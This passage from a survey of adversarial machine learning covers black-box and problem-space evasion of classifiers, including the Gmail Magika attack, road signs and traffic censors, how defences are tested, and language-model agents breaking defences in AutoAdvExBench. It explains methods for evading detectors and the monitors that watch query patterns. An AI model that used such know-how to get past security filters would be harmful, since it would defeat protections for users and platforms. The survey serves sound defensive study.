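The classifier's operator can stop all of this by withholding the scores. Public vision services often return them, as Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) note in *How stealthy is stealthy?*. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) doubt that any security filter would return scores, in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*.

### Following the boundary with labels alone

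Most small perturbations leave the label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only labels learns almost nothing near the original image. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack therefore starts far from the original, at an image the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the original. Each iteration first takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant. If the result is still misclassified, the attack takes a small step towards the original and checks again. It rejects any step that restores the correct label. If the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the steps, about half of the sideways steps should leave the image misclassified. The attack shortens its steps when the share falls well below half.

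The perturbations end up about as small as those of white-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, the median squared change per coordinate was $5.6 \times 10^{-6}$, compared with $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack had the smaller median. Reliably finding small perturbations took more than 100,000 queries.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) makes better use of each label. It starts from a point on the boundary, tries $n$ small random steps $r_i$, and records $z_i = +1$ if the classifier gets the result wrong and $-1$ if it gets it right. The average

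$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i r_i$$

points roughly straight across the boundary into the misclassified region, because the sideways parts of the random steps tend to cancel. The attack moves in that direction, halving the step until the new point is misclassified. It then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original image.

### What a query costs

Researchers usually rank these attacks by their total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is the wrong measure for a filter that looks for malware or banned images. A platform may let a user upload a thousand harmless photographs but suspend the account after a few that the filter flags. They propose

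$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}},$$

where $c_0$ is the base price of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the much larger extra price of a flagged one. In the table below, a query counts as flagged if the classifier gives it the label that the attacker wants to escape. The figures are medians for an ImageNet classifier, for perturbations of size 10 in $\ell_2$ or 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$. The totals for the two redesigned attacks, and the last flagged count, are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

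| Attack | Norm | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | $\ell_2$ | 9,731 | 4,975 |
| Boundary Attack | $\ell_2$ | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | $\ell_2$ | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_2$ | 1,752 | 953 |
| HopSkipJump | $\ell_\infty$ | 3,591 | 1,789 |
| RayS | $\ell_\infty$ | 328 | 244 |
| OPT, redesigned | $\ell_2$ | about 1.7 million | 686 |
| HopSkipJump, redesigned | $\ell_2$ | about 1.1 million | about 610 |

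The original attacks rank the same by flagged queries as by total queries, but the ranking changes when Debenedetti and colleagues redesign them to reduce flagged queries. Suppose an attacker wants to find the boundary on a line divided into 1,000 intervals. Binary search takes about ten queries, and the filter flags about five of them. If the attacker instead starts on the accepted side and moves one interval at a time, the search may take 1,000 queries but stops at the first flag. Searching in two passes, one coarse and one fine, takes at most about 63 queries and produces two flags.

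This favours OPT, the least efficient of the original $\ell_2$ attacks. OPT measures the distance to the boundary in many random directions, whereas HopSkipJump checks only one label per direction. The filter flags about half of HopSkipJump's label checks, and the attacker can do little to reduce that share. A full distance measurement now triggers only one flag and provides far more information than a label check, so OPT overtakes HopSkipJump.

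The redesigned HopSkipJump avoids about 340 flags but makes 1.1 million extra harmless queries, so it is worthwhile only if a flag costs the attacker more than about 3,300 times as much as a harmless query. Debenedetti and colleagues guess from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000. They conclude that $\ell_2$ attacks of this kind may not be worth mounting against real security systems.

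RayS is a more practical threat. It looks for $\ell_\infty$ perturbations by flipping the direction of change in whole blocks of pixels. Debenedetti and colleagues tested it on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures; earlier tests on commercial systems had used three to five. The original attack took 225 queries to reach a median perturbation of 32/255, and 172 of them were flagged. The redesigned version took 311 queries, but only 79 were flagged. The changes were noticeable, but the content was still recognisable. On a platform that restricted an account after seven violations, the attacker would need about 12 accounts instead of 25. The detector charged the same for every query, so the experiment measured the number of flags, not how a platform would respond if it were trying to stop the attack.

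Critics have challenged the result on both flagged and harmless queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that the redesigned attacks neglect the cost of harmless queries, which it estimates at millions for every hundred flagged. The ImageNet figures above imply closer to 200,000 per hundred. That is still a lot, and Debenedetti and colleagues often set the cost of harmless queries to zero when comparing attacks, although the cost formula includes it.

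### Detecting the search

A defender can detect a query-based attack even if the filter flags none of its queries, because the attack sends hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one image. Stateful defences record past queries and look for such sequences. Chen and colleagues proposed one in 2019, and later systems include Blacklight and PIHA, which compares images by perceptual hashes (short codes that stay similar when two pictures look alike). The redesigned $\ell_2$ attacks would be especially exposed to this monitoring because they make a million or more queries per image. Debenedetti and colleagues do not include such monitoring in their measure of stealth.

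Papernot and colleagues suggested spreading the queries over several colluding users. That works against a defence that examines each account separately, but against one that compares queries across all accounts, the attacker has to make the queries themselves less alike. Panebianco and colleagues report that OARS, a method from 2023, lets black-box attacks evade stateful defences, although a firewall may still detect the spike in traffic. An attack that relies purely on transfer sends the target only the finished example, so it leaves no sequence of queries to detect.

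The finished example must still work after the service processes it. Panebianco and colleagues compared four score-based attacks meant to make a classifier label cats as dogs. They measured whether the images survived JPEG compression, whether a simple detector could identify them from their frequency patterns, and whether 127 survey participants noticed the changes. One of the four was their own attack, ECLIPSE, which blurs its gradient estimates and uses a surrogate to decide which pixels to test. This reduced the median number of queries from 9,880 to 8,125.

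| Attack | Survived JPEG | Detector score (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Rated unaltered or only slightly altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.7% | 0.50 | 62.6% |
| SimBA | 2.0% | 0.63 | 27.2% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.3% | 0.73 | 82.3% |
| Square Attack | 15.3% | 0.96 | 8.9% |

An image "survived" if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. In their conclusion, Panebianco and colleagues report that ECLIPSE had 89% success after compression, but that figure includes every image whose confidence fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the confidence passes 0.5, so an image could lose that much and no longer be classified as a dog. The survey used a perturbation budget of 0.05, while the other two tests used 0.1, so the participants never judged the stronger perturbations used in the compression test. The target was a standard research network, not a commercial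 service.

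## Evasion of classifiers in service

An evasion attack in the laboratory succeeds once the label changes, but against a classifier inside a product, the altered input must also achieve the attacker's goal in practice. Malware must still run after the attacker edits it, and a sticker on a road sign must fool a camera from many distances and in changing light. The product usually has other components that may catch what the classifier misses.

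### Feature space and problem space

A malware detector typically converts a program into a list of numbers before classifying it. For example, the list may have a 1 for each permission the program requests and a 0 for each one it doesn't. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of number lists the feature space. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its features $x = \varphi(z)$.

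Gradient attacks search the feature space. With photographs this causes little trouble, because the attacker can set every pixel separately and save the result as an image. With software, $\varphi$ generally has no inverse and no derivative, and a list of features that evades the detector may not belong to any working program. The attacker therefore has to search over sequences of changes $T$ to the program itself:

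$$\min_{T} \; f_t\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to } \Gamma, \qquad \varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta^* + \eta.$$

Here $f_t$ is the same kind of score gap as in Carlini and Wagner's attack, and it is negative once the classifier outputs the target class $t$. The vector $\delta^*$ is the change the attacker wanted, and $\eta$ contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features, which change only because the program must remain valid.

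$\Gamma$ stands for four constraints. The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically. The program must keep its meaning, which the attacker checks with a suite of tests, since no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent. The result must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive preprocessing that does not involve machine learning, such as image compression or the removal of dead code. An earlier attack on Android detectors, by Grosse and colleagues, did not meet this last constraint, because it added entries to an app's manifest file that a check for unused permissions could remove.

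Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear detector gives a malicious app a score of $+1.0$ and flags anything above zero. Two features common in harmless apps have weights of $-0.7$ and $-0.6$, so adding both should bring the score to $-0.3$. But the code for one also requires a web address with a weight of $+0.2$, and the code for the other requires a permission with a weight of $+0.3$. These side effects raise the score to $+0.2$, so the detector still flags the app. Adding a third harmless feature, with a weight of $-0.5$ and a side effect of $+0.1$, brings the score to $-0.2$. The attacker has then changed six features to evade the detector, instead of the two predicted by the feature-space calculation.

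The size of the change matters little in malware. A small norm suits images because a person has to see the same picture before and after. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) points out that no human judge decides whether a file is malware; that depends on whether the file does harm. A malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malicious if it still works, and malware authors already produce many different copies through encryption and repacking. High robust accuracy at a small $\varepsilon$ is therefore poor evidence that a malware detector is secure.

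Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no change within the feature-space constraints evades the classifier, then no change to the real object does either. They also prove that the converse holds if the attacker can produce any permitted combination of features, which is roughly true of pixels but not of most software. To use the first result, a defender must show that no feature change a working program could exhibit, including large ones, evades the classifier.

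Their own attack targets DREBIN, a linear detector of Android malware, and assumes full knowledge of the detector. The attack copies pieces of code from harmless apps into a malicious one. Each piece includes the feature the attacker wants to add, the functions it calls and the statements that prepare its inputs, so the addition is real code. Because the attack only adds code, the malicious part keeps working. In experiments with 170,000 apps, the attack evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version whose weights are spread more evenly, which forces an attacker to change more features. Generating an app took a few minutes on average.

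### The Gmail attachment classifier

Gmail handles too many attachments to run its most compute-intensive malware scanners on all of them. According to Nasr and colleagues, a fast scanner first looks for signatures of known malware, then file-type classifiers identify each file's type and route it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs. One of these classifiers is Magika, Google's open-source neural network, which reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, taken equally from the beginning, middle and end. If an attacker can make Magika mistake a malicious PDF for another file type, the file may go to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malicious PDFs, which spares the attacker the harder task of fooling the PDF scanner.

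When the study began, Gmail was using the parameters Google had published, so anybody could compute exact gradients. Bytes take whole-number values, so the researchers couldn't take a small step along the gradient. They instead adapted an algorithm from attacks on language models. It uses the gradient to shortlist promising substitutions, tries a sample of them and keeps the best.

The first attack on Magika did not require the altered files to keep working. Changing five bytes fooled the classifier on 90% of 1,130 files covering 113 types. The second attack, tested on seven common formats, changed only bytes that a program opening the file would ignore, such as those in comments. Under this problem-space constraint, reaching 90% took 13 bytes, and the attack always succeeded with enough changes. Microsoft Office files needed the most changes.

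The 90% figure measures how often Magika got the file type wrong, not the share of malware that Gmail would deliver. Nasr and colleagues tested the full pipeline only as a proof of concept, with one malicious PDF chosen because popular antivirus scanners did not detect it. They had to remove its file extension, because Gmail also routes files by extension, and they had to get it past older file-type tools. Gmail then delivered it to a second account they controlled. Some computers can't determine how to open a file without an extension, which limits the attack's practical value. The researchers also verified that the malicious behaviour survived for the files in this test, but did not verify this across all formats.

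They then worked with Google's engineers to look for a private version of the classifier that would resist attacks on the public one. They assumed that the attacker knows the defence and can train surrogates, but doesn't know the private parameters or any secret key.

| How the private model differs | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|
| New random seed in training | 35% success with 10 bytes and one surrogate; more surrogates brought it close to the white-box result |
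| Secret choice of which bytes to read | Over 90% success with a large set of surrogates |
| Adversarial training | Nearly 100% success beyond the budget used in training |
| Gradients trained to differ from the public model's | Little success at first, but much more with extra surrogates |
| One round of AES under a secret key | 20% success with 50 bytes and 512 surrogates |

Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when the training attack could change 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it could change 15.

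Google deployed the last defence, which uses AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard. AES scrambles data in 16-byte blocks over several rounds. The defence applies a single round to each file's bytes and trains the network to classify the scrambled version. Identical blocks scramble identically, so the network can still learn regularities such as the standard opening of a PDF. However, changing one byte affects the scrambled block in a way that depends on the key, so a surrogate trained with a different key gives the attacker misleading gradients. The single round adds less than a microsecond per file, but additional rounds hurt accuracy badly.

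The drop from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes exaggerates the effect of the scrambling, because only the first attacker knew the parameters. Secrecy alone accounts for part of the difference, as the first row of the table shows. The tests also used different numbers of surrogates, up to 4,096 against the secret choice of bytes and 512 against AES. Some of the remaining 20% may not come from transfer, since random changes to enough bytes also cause errors. An attacker who obtains the key, or who has a large enough budget for searching against the live system, can still succeed.

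Releasing Magika gave attackers exact gradients without querying Gmail, so they could avoid the traces that query attacks leave. It also let outside researchers test a component of a real product, as Magika's creators had invited them to do. The study by Nasr and colleagues is weak evidence for that benefit, because they worked at Google and Google DeepMind, got their test files directly from Magika's creators, and might have found the flaw in a closed model too. The stronger lesson is that it is risky to run exactly the published model in production. Google can now keep the architecture, the code and even the defence public while keeping the key secret, as is normal in cryptography. Nasr and colleagues released the code for the defence and withheld the code for the attack.

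### Road signs and network packets

An attacker who puts a sticker on a sign has no control over the image that reaches the classifier. The camera may be near or far, the light changes, and the car approaches at an angle. A standard remedy is to optimise the perturbation over a range of simulated conditions:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\, \ell(r(x + \delta), y; w) \,\big],$$

where each $r$ is a random change of viewpoint, scale or brightness. NIST gives two early examples of physical attacks: Sharif and colleagues printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition, and Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on road signs. The stickers were plainly visible, so the perturbation was large where it occurred, and the attack relied on people taking it for ordinary wear or graffiti. Object detectors are harder to fool than classifiers, since they examine many overlapping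 regions of an image at different scales and the attack has to work in several of them.

These attacks mostly targeted researchers' own models. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its printed speed-limit signs, made without access to the model, consistently fooled a production car's perception system in real driving.

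*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, reports the first large-scale measurement of these attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some published attacks worked 100% of the time against specific functions of specific systems, but they didn't generalise, and overall success was much lower than academic results had suggested. One likely reason is a common design feature called spatial memorisation.

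Suppose a system remembers a sign once it has recognised it, and the camera captures 20 usable frames on the approach. An attack that hides the sign in 95% of frames has to succeed in all 20, which would have a probability of $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, if the frames were independent. An attack that makes the system detect a false sign needs to succeed only once, so a 5% chance per frame would give 64% overall. Neighbouring frames are far from independent, so the true figures would differ. The example still shows that memory can protect against one attack while helping another, and that a per-frame success rate is a poor guide to how often either attack succeeds over the whole approach.

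Network traffic imposes a different restriction, because the attacker has to act before seeing what comes next. In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) study classifiers that judge an encrypted connection by the sizes, directions and timing of its first packets, usually the first 30. In their experiments, a person tries to get past a censor by making blocked traffic look like one specific permitted application. NetGuise can pad or delay packets, but it cannot shrink them, send them early or reverse their direction. It also needs a cooperating relay on the far side of the censor to shape the traffic coming back.

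NetGuise fooled the classifier 82.0% of the time on one dataset and 81.8% on another when it could use all the early packets to choose its changes. In live traffic, it has to choose its changes to each packet using only the earlier ones. Under that restriction, its success rate fell to 33.2% and 5.6%, still higher than the strongest rival method's 15.5% and 4.1%. Testing on complete recordings would therefore have overstated live success by a factor of about 2.5 on the first dataset and nearly 15 on the second.

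NetGuise learns from local surrogates and sends no queries to the censor's classifier while it runs. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) calls gradient attacks against network intrusion detectors impractical, partly because outsiders can neither see nor query the model. Surrogates offer a way around that obstacle. The paper's other objection, that network features depend on one another and can't vary freely, better fits the low success rates on live traffic.

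### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that the attacks in most research papers have little to do with those criminals use. The group includes researchers from Meta and the security company Norton.

An attacker usually has to defeat a whole system, not just one classifier. Facebook's defence against spam, for example, has four layers, which check in turn whether a script is performing the action, whether the account is fake or stolen, whether the account behaves like a spammer's, and whether the content itself breaks the rules. The deep-learning classifiers that researchers usually attack are mostly used in the final layer. If someone submits thousands of slightly different images to find the decision boundary, the first layer is likely to stop them because the submissions are automated.

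They also assume that attackers often can't see what the system is doing. A blocked spammer doesn't know which layer blocked them. Facebook may ban the account, show a puzzle or wait, and it may respond differently to the same post at different times. The attacks in the previous section need a label or score for each query, but here the attacker may get neither.

The third premise is that attackers use the cheapest method that works. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says the expense lies in engineering a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common marks, not in the optimisation. They also examine a 2021 competition in which contestants altered ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors. Four teams achieved a perfect score, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team with the fewest queries had two people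 and finished on day 42, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The winners had planned to train surrogates, but then relied on their knowledge of HTML to save queries. Elapsed days are a rough measure of effort, particularly since the winners deliberately waited to see how others did.

Berlin's point can also support the opposite conclusion. A tool that is expensive to build but cheap to reuse could be built by one group, which then sells access. Pierazzi and colleagues call this "adversarial-malware as a service" and consider it realistic because each of their apps took only a few minutes to produce. The economic premise therefore depends on simple methods continuing to work. If defenders block those, the expensive tool becomes more attractive.

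The main evidence that simple methods work comes from phishing. In July 2022 a commercial detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with known brands, marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and referred them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed about 4,600 of these pages, stopping once they had found 100 possible adversarial examples. The attackers had changed the lettering of the company's name in 25 of the 100, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped it in 20. In others they had masked, stretched or omitted the logo, and some pages combined several changes. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades. *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024) also found that removing the logo defeats detectors that identify a brand by its logo.

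This shows that simple tricks are common, but it is much weaker evidence that gradient attacks are absent. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about. A successful gradient attack can make a classifier confident in the wrong answer, and the analysts would never have seen a page like that. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, which is a poor way to find perturbations designed to be hard to see. They acknowledge that they can't establish how any page was made without asking the attacker. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reuses the 100 pages, repeats this caution. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues ask, "Do real attackers compute gradients?" and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

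The definition of an adversarial example does not require a gradient, so whether the 100 pages qualify depends on the constraint placed on the changes. A phishing page with a cropped logo is still a phishing page, so it qualifies if the page only has to remain able to deceive a victim. It would not qualify if the change had to have a small norm. The detector was also uncertain about these pages, but not necessarily wrong. NIST calls all 100 adversarial examples without mentioning this.

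NIST also lists attacks on ID.me, a face-recognition service that US state agencies used to check applicants for unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, the company recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes, or pictures and videos of other people. NIST doesn't say how many succeeded. A mask that makes the system accept the wrong person loosely fits the definition, if the person's bare face counts as the original input. A video of somebody else fits less well, because the face matcher may identify that face correctly and the error is treating a recording as a live person. In another case, US prosecutors said that a man from New Jersey wore various wigs to verify false driving licences in a $2.5 million fraud. If those licences carried his own photograph, the face comparison was correct and the error was accepting the documents. All of these are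 evasion in the ordinary security sense, but only some involve a classifier's mistake on an altered input.

Records of incidents don't settle the dispute. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held over 1,600 reports, and Apruzzese and colleagues got two results when they searched it for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". None gave evidence of a real gradient-based attack. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has more technical cases. According to NIST, in two of them the security company Palo Alto Networks evaded deep-learning detectors, one for malware's control traffic and one for domain names generated by botnets. Researchers also found a universal bypass for Cylance's malware detector, and others trained a surrogate of Proofpoint's email filter and used it to attack the real one. All four were demonstrations, and none led to real-world attacks.

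*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and considers who would carry out each attack and what they would gain. In some cases the attack would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. In the published version, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude that many such threats don't justify the cost of a robust model, because an attack is unlikely or a defence that doesn't use machine learning works better. They accept that robustness is necessary in some deployments.

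Gmail may be a case in which an attacker would do well to use gradients, as Nasr and colleagues argue, and their study weakens several of the premises above. The model was public, so the attacker could see it. One weak component decided which of the strong ones would examine the file, so having several components helped less than it should have. The method also took little effort compared with disguising malware well enough to fool a specialised scanner. Even so, the researchers had to deal with file extensions and signature checks, as Apruzzese and colleagues would have predicted, and they had Google's permission. They concede that a real attacker might make random changes and keep the best, without computing any gradients.

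In 2026, Wu and colleagues tested NetGuise on datasets and in a controlled network. In May of that year, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited Apruzzese and colleagues for the claim that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. Such evidence would be hard to collect, since a successful evasion may raise no alarm and the altered file seldom shows how the attacker chose the changes.

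## Defences against evasion and how they are tested

Researchers attack a classifier themselves and report its accuracy, because a defender can't learn from incident records whether it would withstand a capable attacker. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack. Certified accuracy is the share it gets right with a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes its answer.

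What a defender wants to know is the accuracy against the best possible attack:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C(x_i+\delta) = y_i\,\big].$$

Nobody can compute the worst-case accuracy of a large network exactly. Robust accuracy, measured by running an attack, is an upper bound on it. Certified accuracy is a lower bound, because a proof method may fail on an input that is in fact safe. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 images correctly, 750 remain correct under attack, and 400 are proven safe. Its worst-case accuracy on those images is between 40% and 75%.

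### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence trains the classifier on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta, y; w)\Big].$$

The attacker maximizes the loss in the inner problem, and the trainer minimizes that maximum in the outer one. Each training step draws a batch, runs projected gradient descent (PGD) on every image against the current parameters, holds the resulting perturbations fixed, and takes an ordinary SGD step on the perturbed images. Because the SGD step changes the parameters, the perturbations must be recomputed for the next training step.

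*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the common adversarial training recipe of ten PGD steps per image, which takes nine times as much computation per iteration as normal training. Robust models also need far more data. The paper's best model for CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the dataset's own training set.

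Many recent models use a variant called TRADES, which separates the two things the trainer wants:

$$\ell(x, y; w) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_w(x)\,\|\,p_w(x+\delta)\big).$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second uses KL, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, to penalise any change in the predicted probabilities $p_w$ when the attacker perturbs the image. Raising $\beta$ makes predictions more stable but reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5.

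Adversarial training needs a strong attack to generate its training examples. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) note in *MeanSparse* that training on single-step perturbations takes little compute but generalises poorly to stronger attacks, while training on PGD generalises better. Neither method provides a proof of robustness.

### Randomised smoothing and formal verification

Randomised smoothing does come with one, for which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard form in 2019. Take any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$, that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and outputs the class that $f$ chooses most often:

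$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta) = c\big], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

If the top class has probability at least $p_A > \tfrac12$, then $g$ gives the same answer for every perturbation with an $\ell_2$ norm below

$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p_A),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.326 and $R$ is about 1.16.

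The proof finds the worst $f$ consistent with $p_A$, which is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's step. For this $f$, a step of length $r$ lowers the top class's probability from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - r/\sigma)$. In the example, a step of length 1 lowers it from 0.99 to 0.63, and a step of length 1.16 lowers it to one half. Any other $f$ with the same $p_A$ gives the top class at least as high a probability after the same step.

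The defender has to estimate $p_A$ by sampling, so the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence, and the number of samples limits the radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can claim with 99.9% confidence only that $p_A$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.23. With 100,000 unanimous copies the radius is 1.91, but the network has to run 100,000 times for one image. More noise would also enlarge the radius, provided $f$ could still recognise the noisy images.

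Most benchmarks use $\ell_\infty$ budgets, but an $\ell_2$ radius $R$ guarantees robustness only to $\ell_\infty$ changes of up to $R/\sqrt{d}$ for an image with $d$ coordinates. For CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072, a radius of 1.16 covers changes of about 5/255 per coordinate, less than the usual budget of 8/255. For a 224 by 224 colour photograph, the same radius covers less than 1/255.

Formal verification aims for a similar proof about the original network, without added noise. Exact methods use the fact that a ReLU, the most common kind of unit, outputs either its input or zero. Once a method fixes which of the two each unit outputs, the network is linear and easy to check. But $k$ undecided units give up to $2^k$ cases, so 50 units can give about $10^{15}$. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

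Faster methods calculate bounds layer by layer, but these bounds can be too loose to use. Suppose two hidden units always have equal outputs between 0 and 0.6, and the class depends on the sign of the score $h_1 - h_2 + 0.1$. The score is always 0.1, so no attack can succeed. A method that bounds each unit separately can't prove this, because it only places the score between $-0.5$ and $0.7$, a range that includes both signs.

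Verification can therefore determine whether a small network is robust, or a somewhat larger one if the perturbation budget is tiny. Smoothing scales much better because it needs only the network's outputs, but neither method can show that the chosen budget is the right one.

### Why so many published defences failed

A defence can make gradient attacks fail without making adversarial examples any rarer. The earlier linear classifier with 1,000 coordinates gave an input a score of $+0.5$, and the attacker could move each coordinate by 0.1. If the defender rounds every coordinate to the nearest 0.1 before classifying, a tiny change in the input has no effect on the score almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The defence would look highly effective in a test with PGD. But moving a coordinate by 0.1 also moves its rounded value by 0.1, so the original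 attack still lowers the score by 1.0 and flips the class.

Researchers call this gradient masking, or obfuscated gradients. It is the most common reason for mistaken claims of robustness, according to *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025). If a defence uses rounding, the attacker can apply the rounding when computing the output but ignore it when computing the gradient. If a defence makes random choices, the attacker can average the gradient over many of them.

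The other recurring mistake was to test a defence only with attacks designed for undefended classifiers. If the defender adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, existing attacks may trigger it every time because their objective does not reward avoiding it. An adaptive attacker adds the detector's score to the objective and fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner broke ten detection methods in 2017.

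Larger re-evaluations followed. Athalye and colleagues (2018) report in their abstract that they broke six of nine defences completely and one partially, although Carlini, Rando and colleagues credit them with breaking eight. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen in 2020. The designers of most of those thirteen had already tried adaptive attacks, so the advice to test adaptively had evidently not been enough. Croce and colleagues broke nine more in 2022, all of which adapt at test time.

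Later analysis has overturned more than thirty peer-reviewed defences. This count can't be used to estimate how often defences fail, because researchers choose to attack defences that look breakable. The overturned defences are also a small part of the literature. When Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched for defences to include in their benchmark, they found 1,652 papers that might describe one and 211 distinct defences with public code, but they could get the code from only 46 papers to run.

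AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, runs four attacks that leave the evaluator no settings to choose: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a search for the smallest perturbation, and the Square Attack, which uses no gradients and so isn't misled when a defence masks them. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports more than 50 models tested with it. In the original study, almost every robust accuracy it measured was lower than the defence's designers had reported. It is now the standard test on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard.

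However, a fixed set of attacks does not adapt to the defence, so a new defence might beat these four by accident or design. RobustBench therefore restricts which kinds of defence may enter and accepts lower scores that outsiders obtain with adaptive attacks. Another check compares white-box with black-box results. A black-box attacker has less information and shouldn't do better, so if one does, the gradients are probably misleading. For example, adversarial examples made on a surrogate model fooled Papernot and colleagues' adversarially trained digit classifier more often than a step along its own gradient did. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing tool, screens for such discrepancies with a threshold of 15 points.

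### Can machines do the breaking?

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason so few defences are re-evaluated. AutoAdvExBench measures how far language-model agents can replace the expert. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and must return perturbed images within a fixed budget. Carlini, Rando and colleagues count a defence as broken if its accuracy on these images falls below half its clean accuracy.

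In the first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the real ones. It failed most often at the first step, getting the defence to run in the required form, which it managed for 31 of the 51 defences. It obtained a gradient for 22, carried out a single-step attack on 13 and completed a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

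Obfuscated gradients misled the agents, as they had misled people. In one case, an agent replaced a step that had no gradient with an invented step that summed the input pixels. The code ran, but the resulting gradient gave the attack no useful direction.

The figures had risen by the version published later that year, in which Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and a combination of agents broke 37%. These are 2025 models, so current agents can probably break at least as many. The results don't settle how strong the defences are, because some of the implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

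AutoAdvExBench works because a program can check the answer. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that research on language models lacks this advantage. Three of the four researchers also worked on AutoAdvExBench. For image classifiers, the attacker's goal is a wrong label, changes to the image have a numerical limit, and gradients give a strong automatic attack. For language models, there is no formal definition of a harmful answer and no natural limit on the input, and people still find better attacks than optimisation algorithms do. Companies also update their models without notice, so nobody can repeat a test. Since a decade of work did not solve the well-defined image problem, the researchers see little hope of measurable progress on language models. Classifiers that screen language-model traffic face much of the same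 difficulty, because the content they have to catch has no formal definition either.

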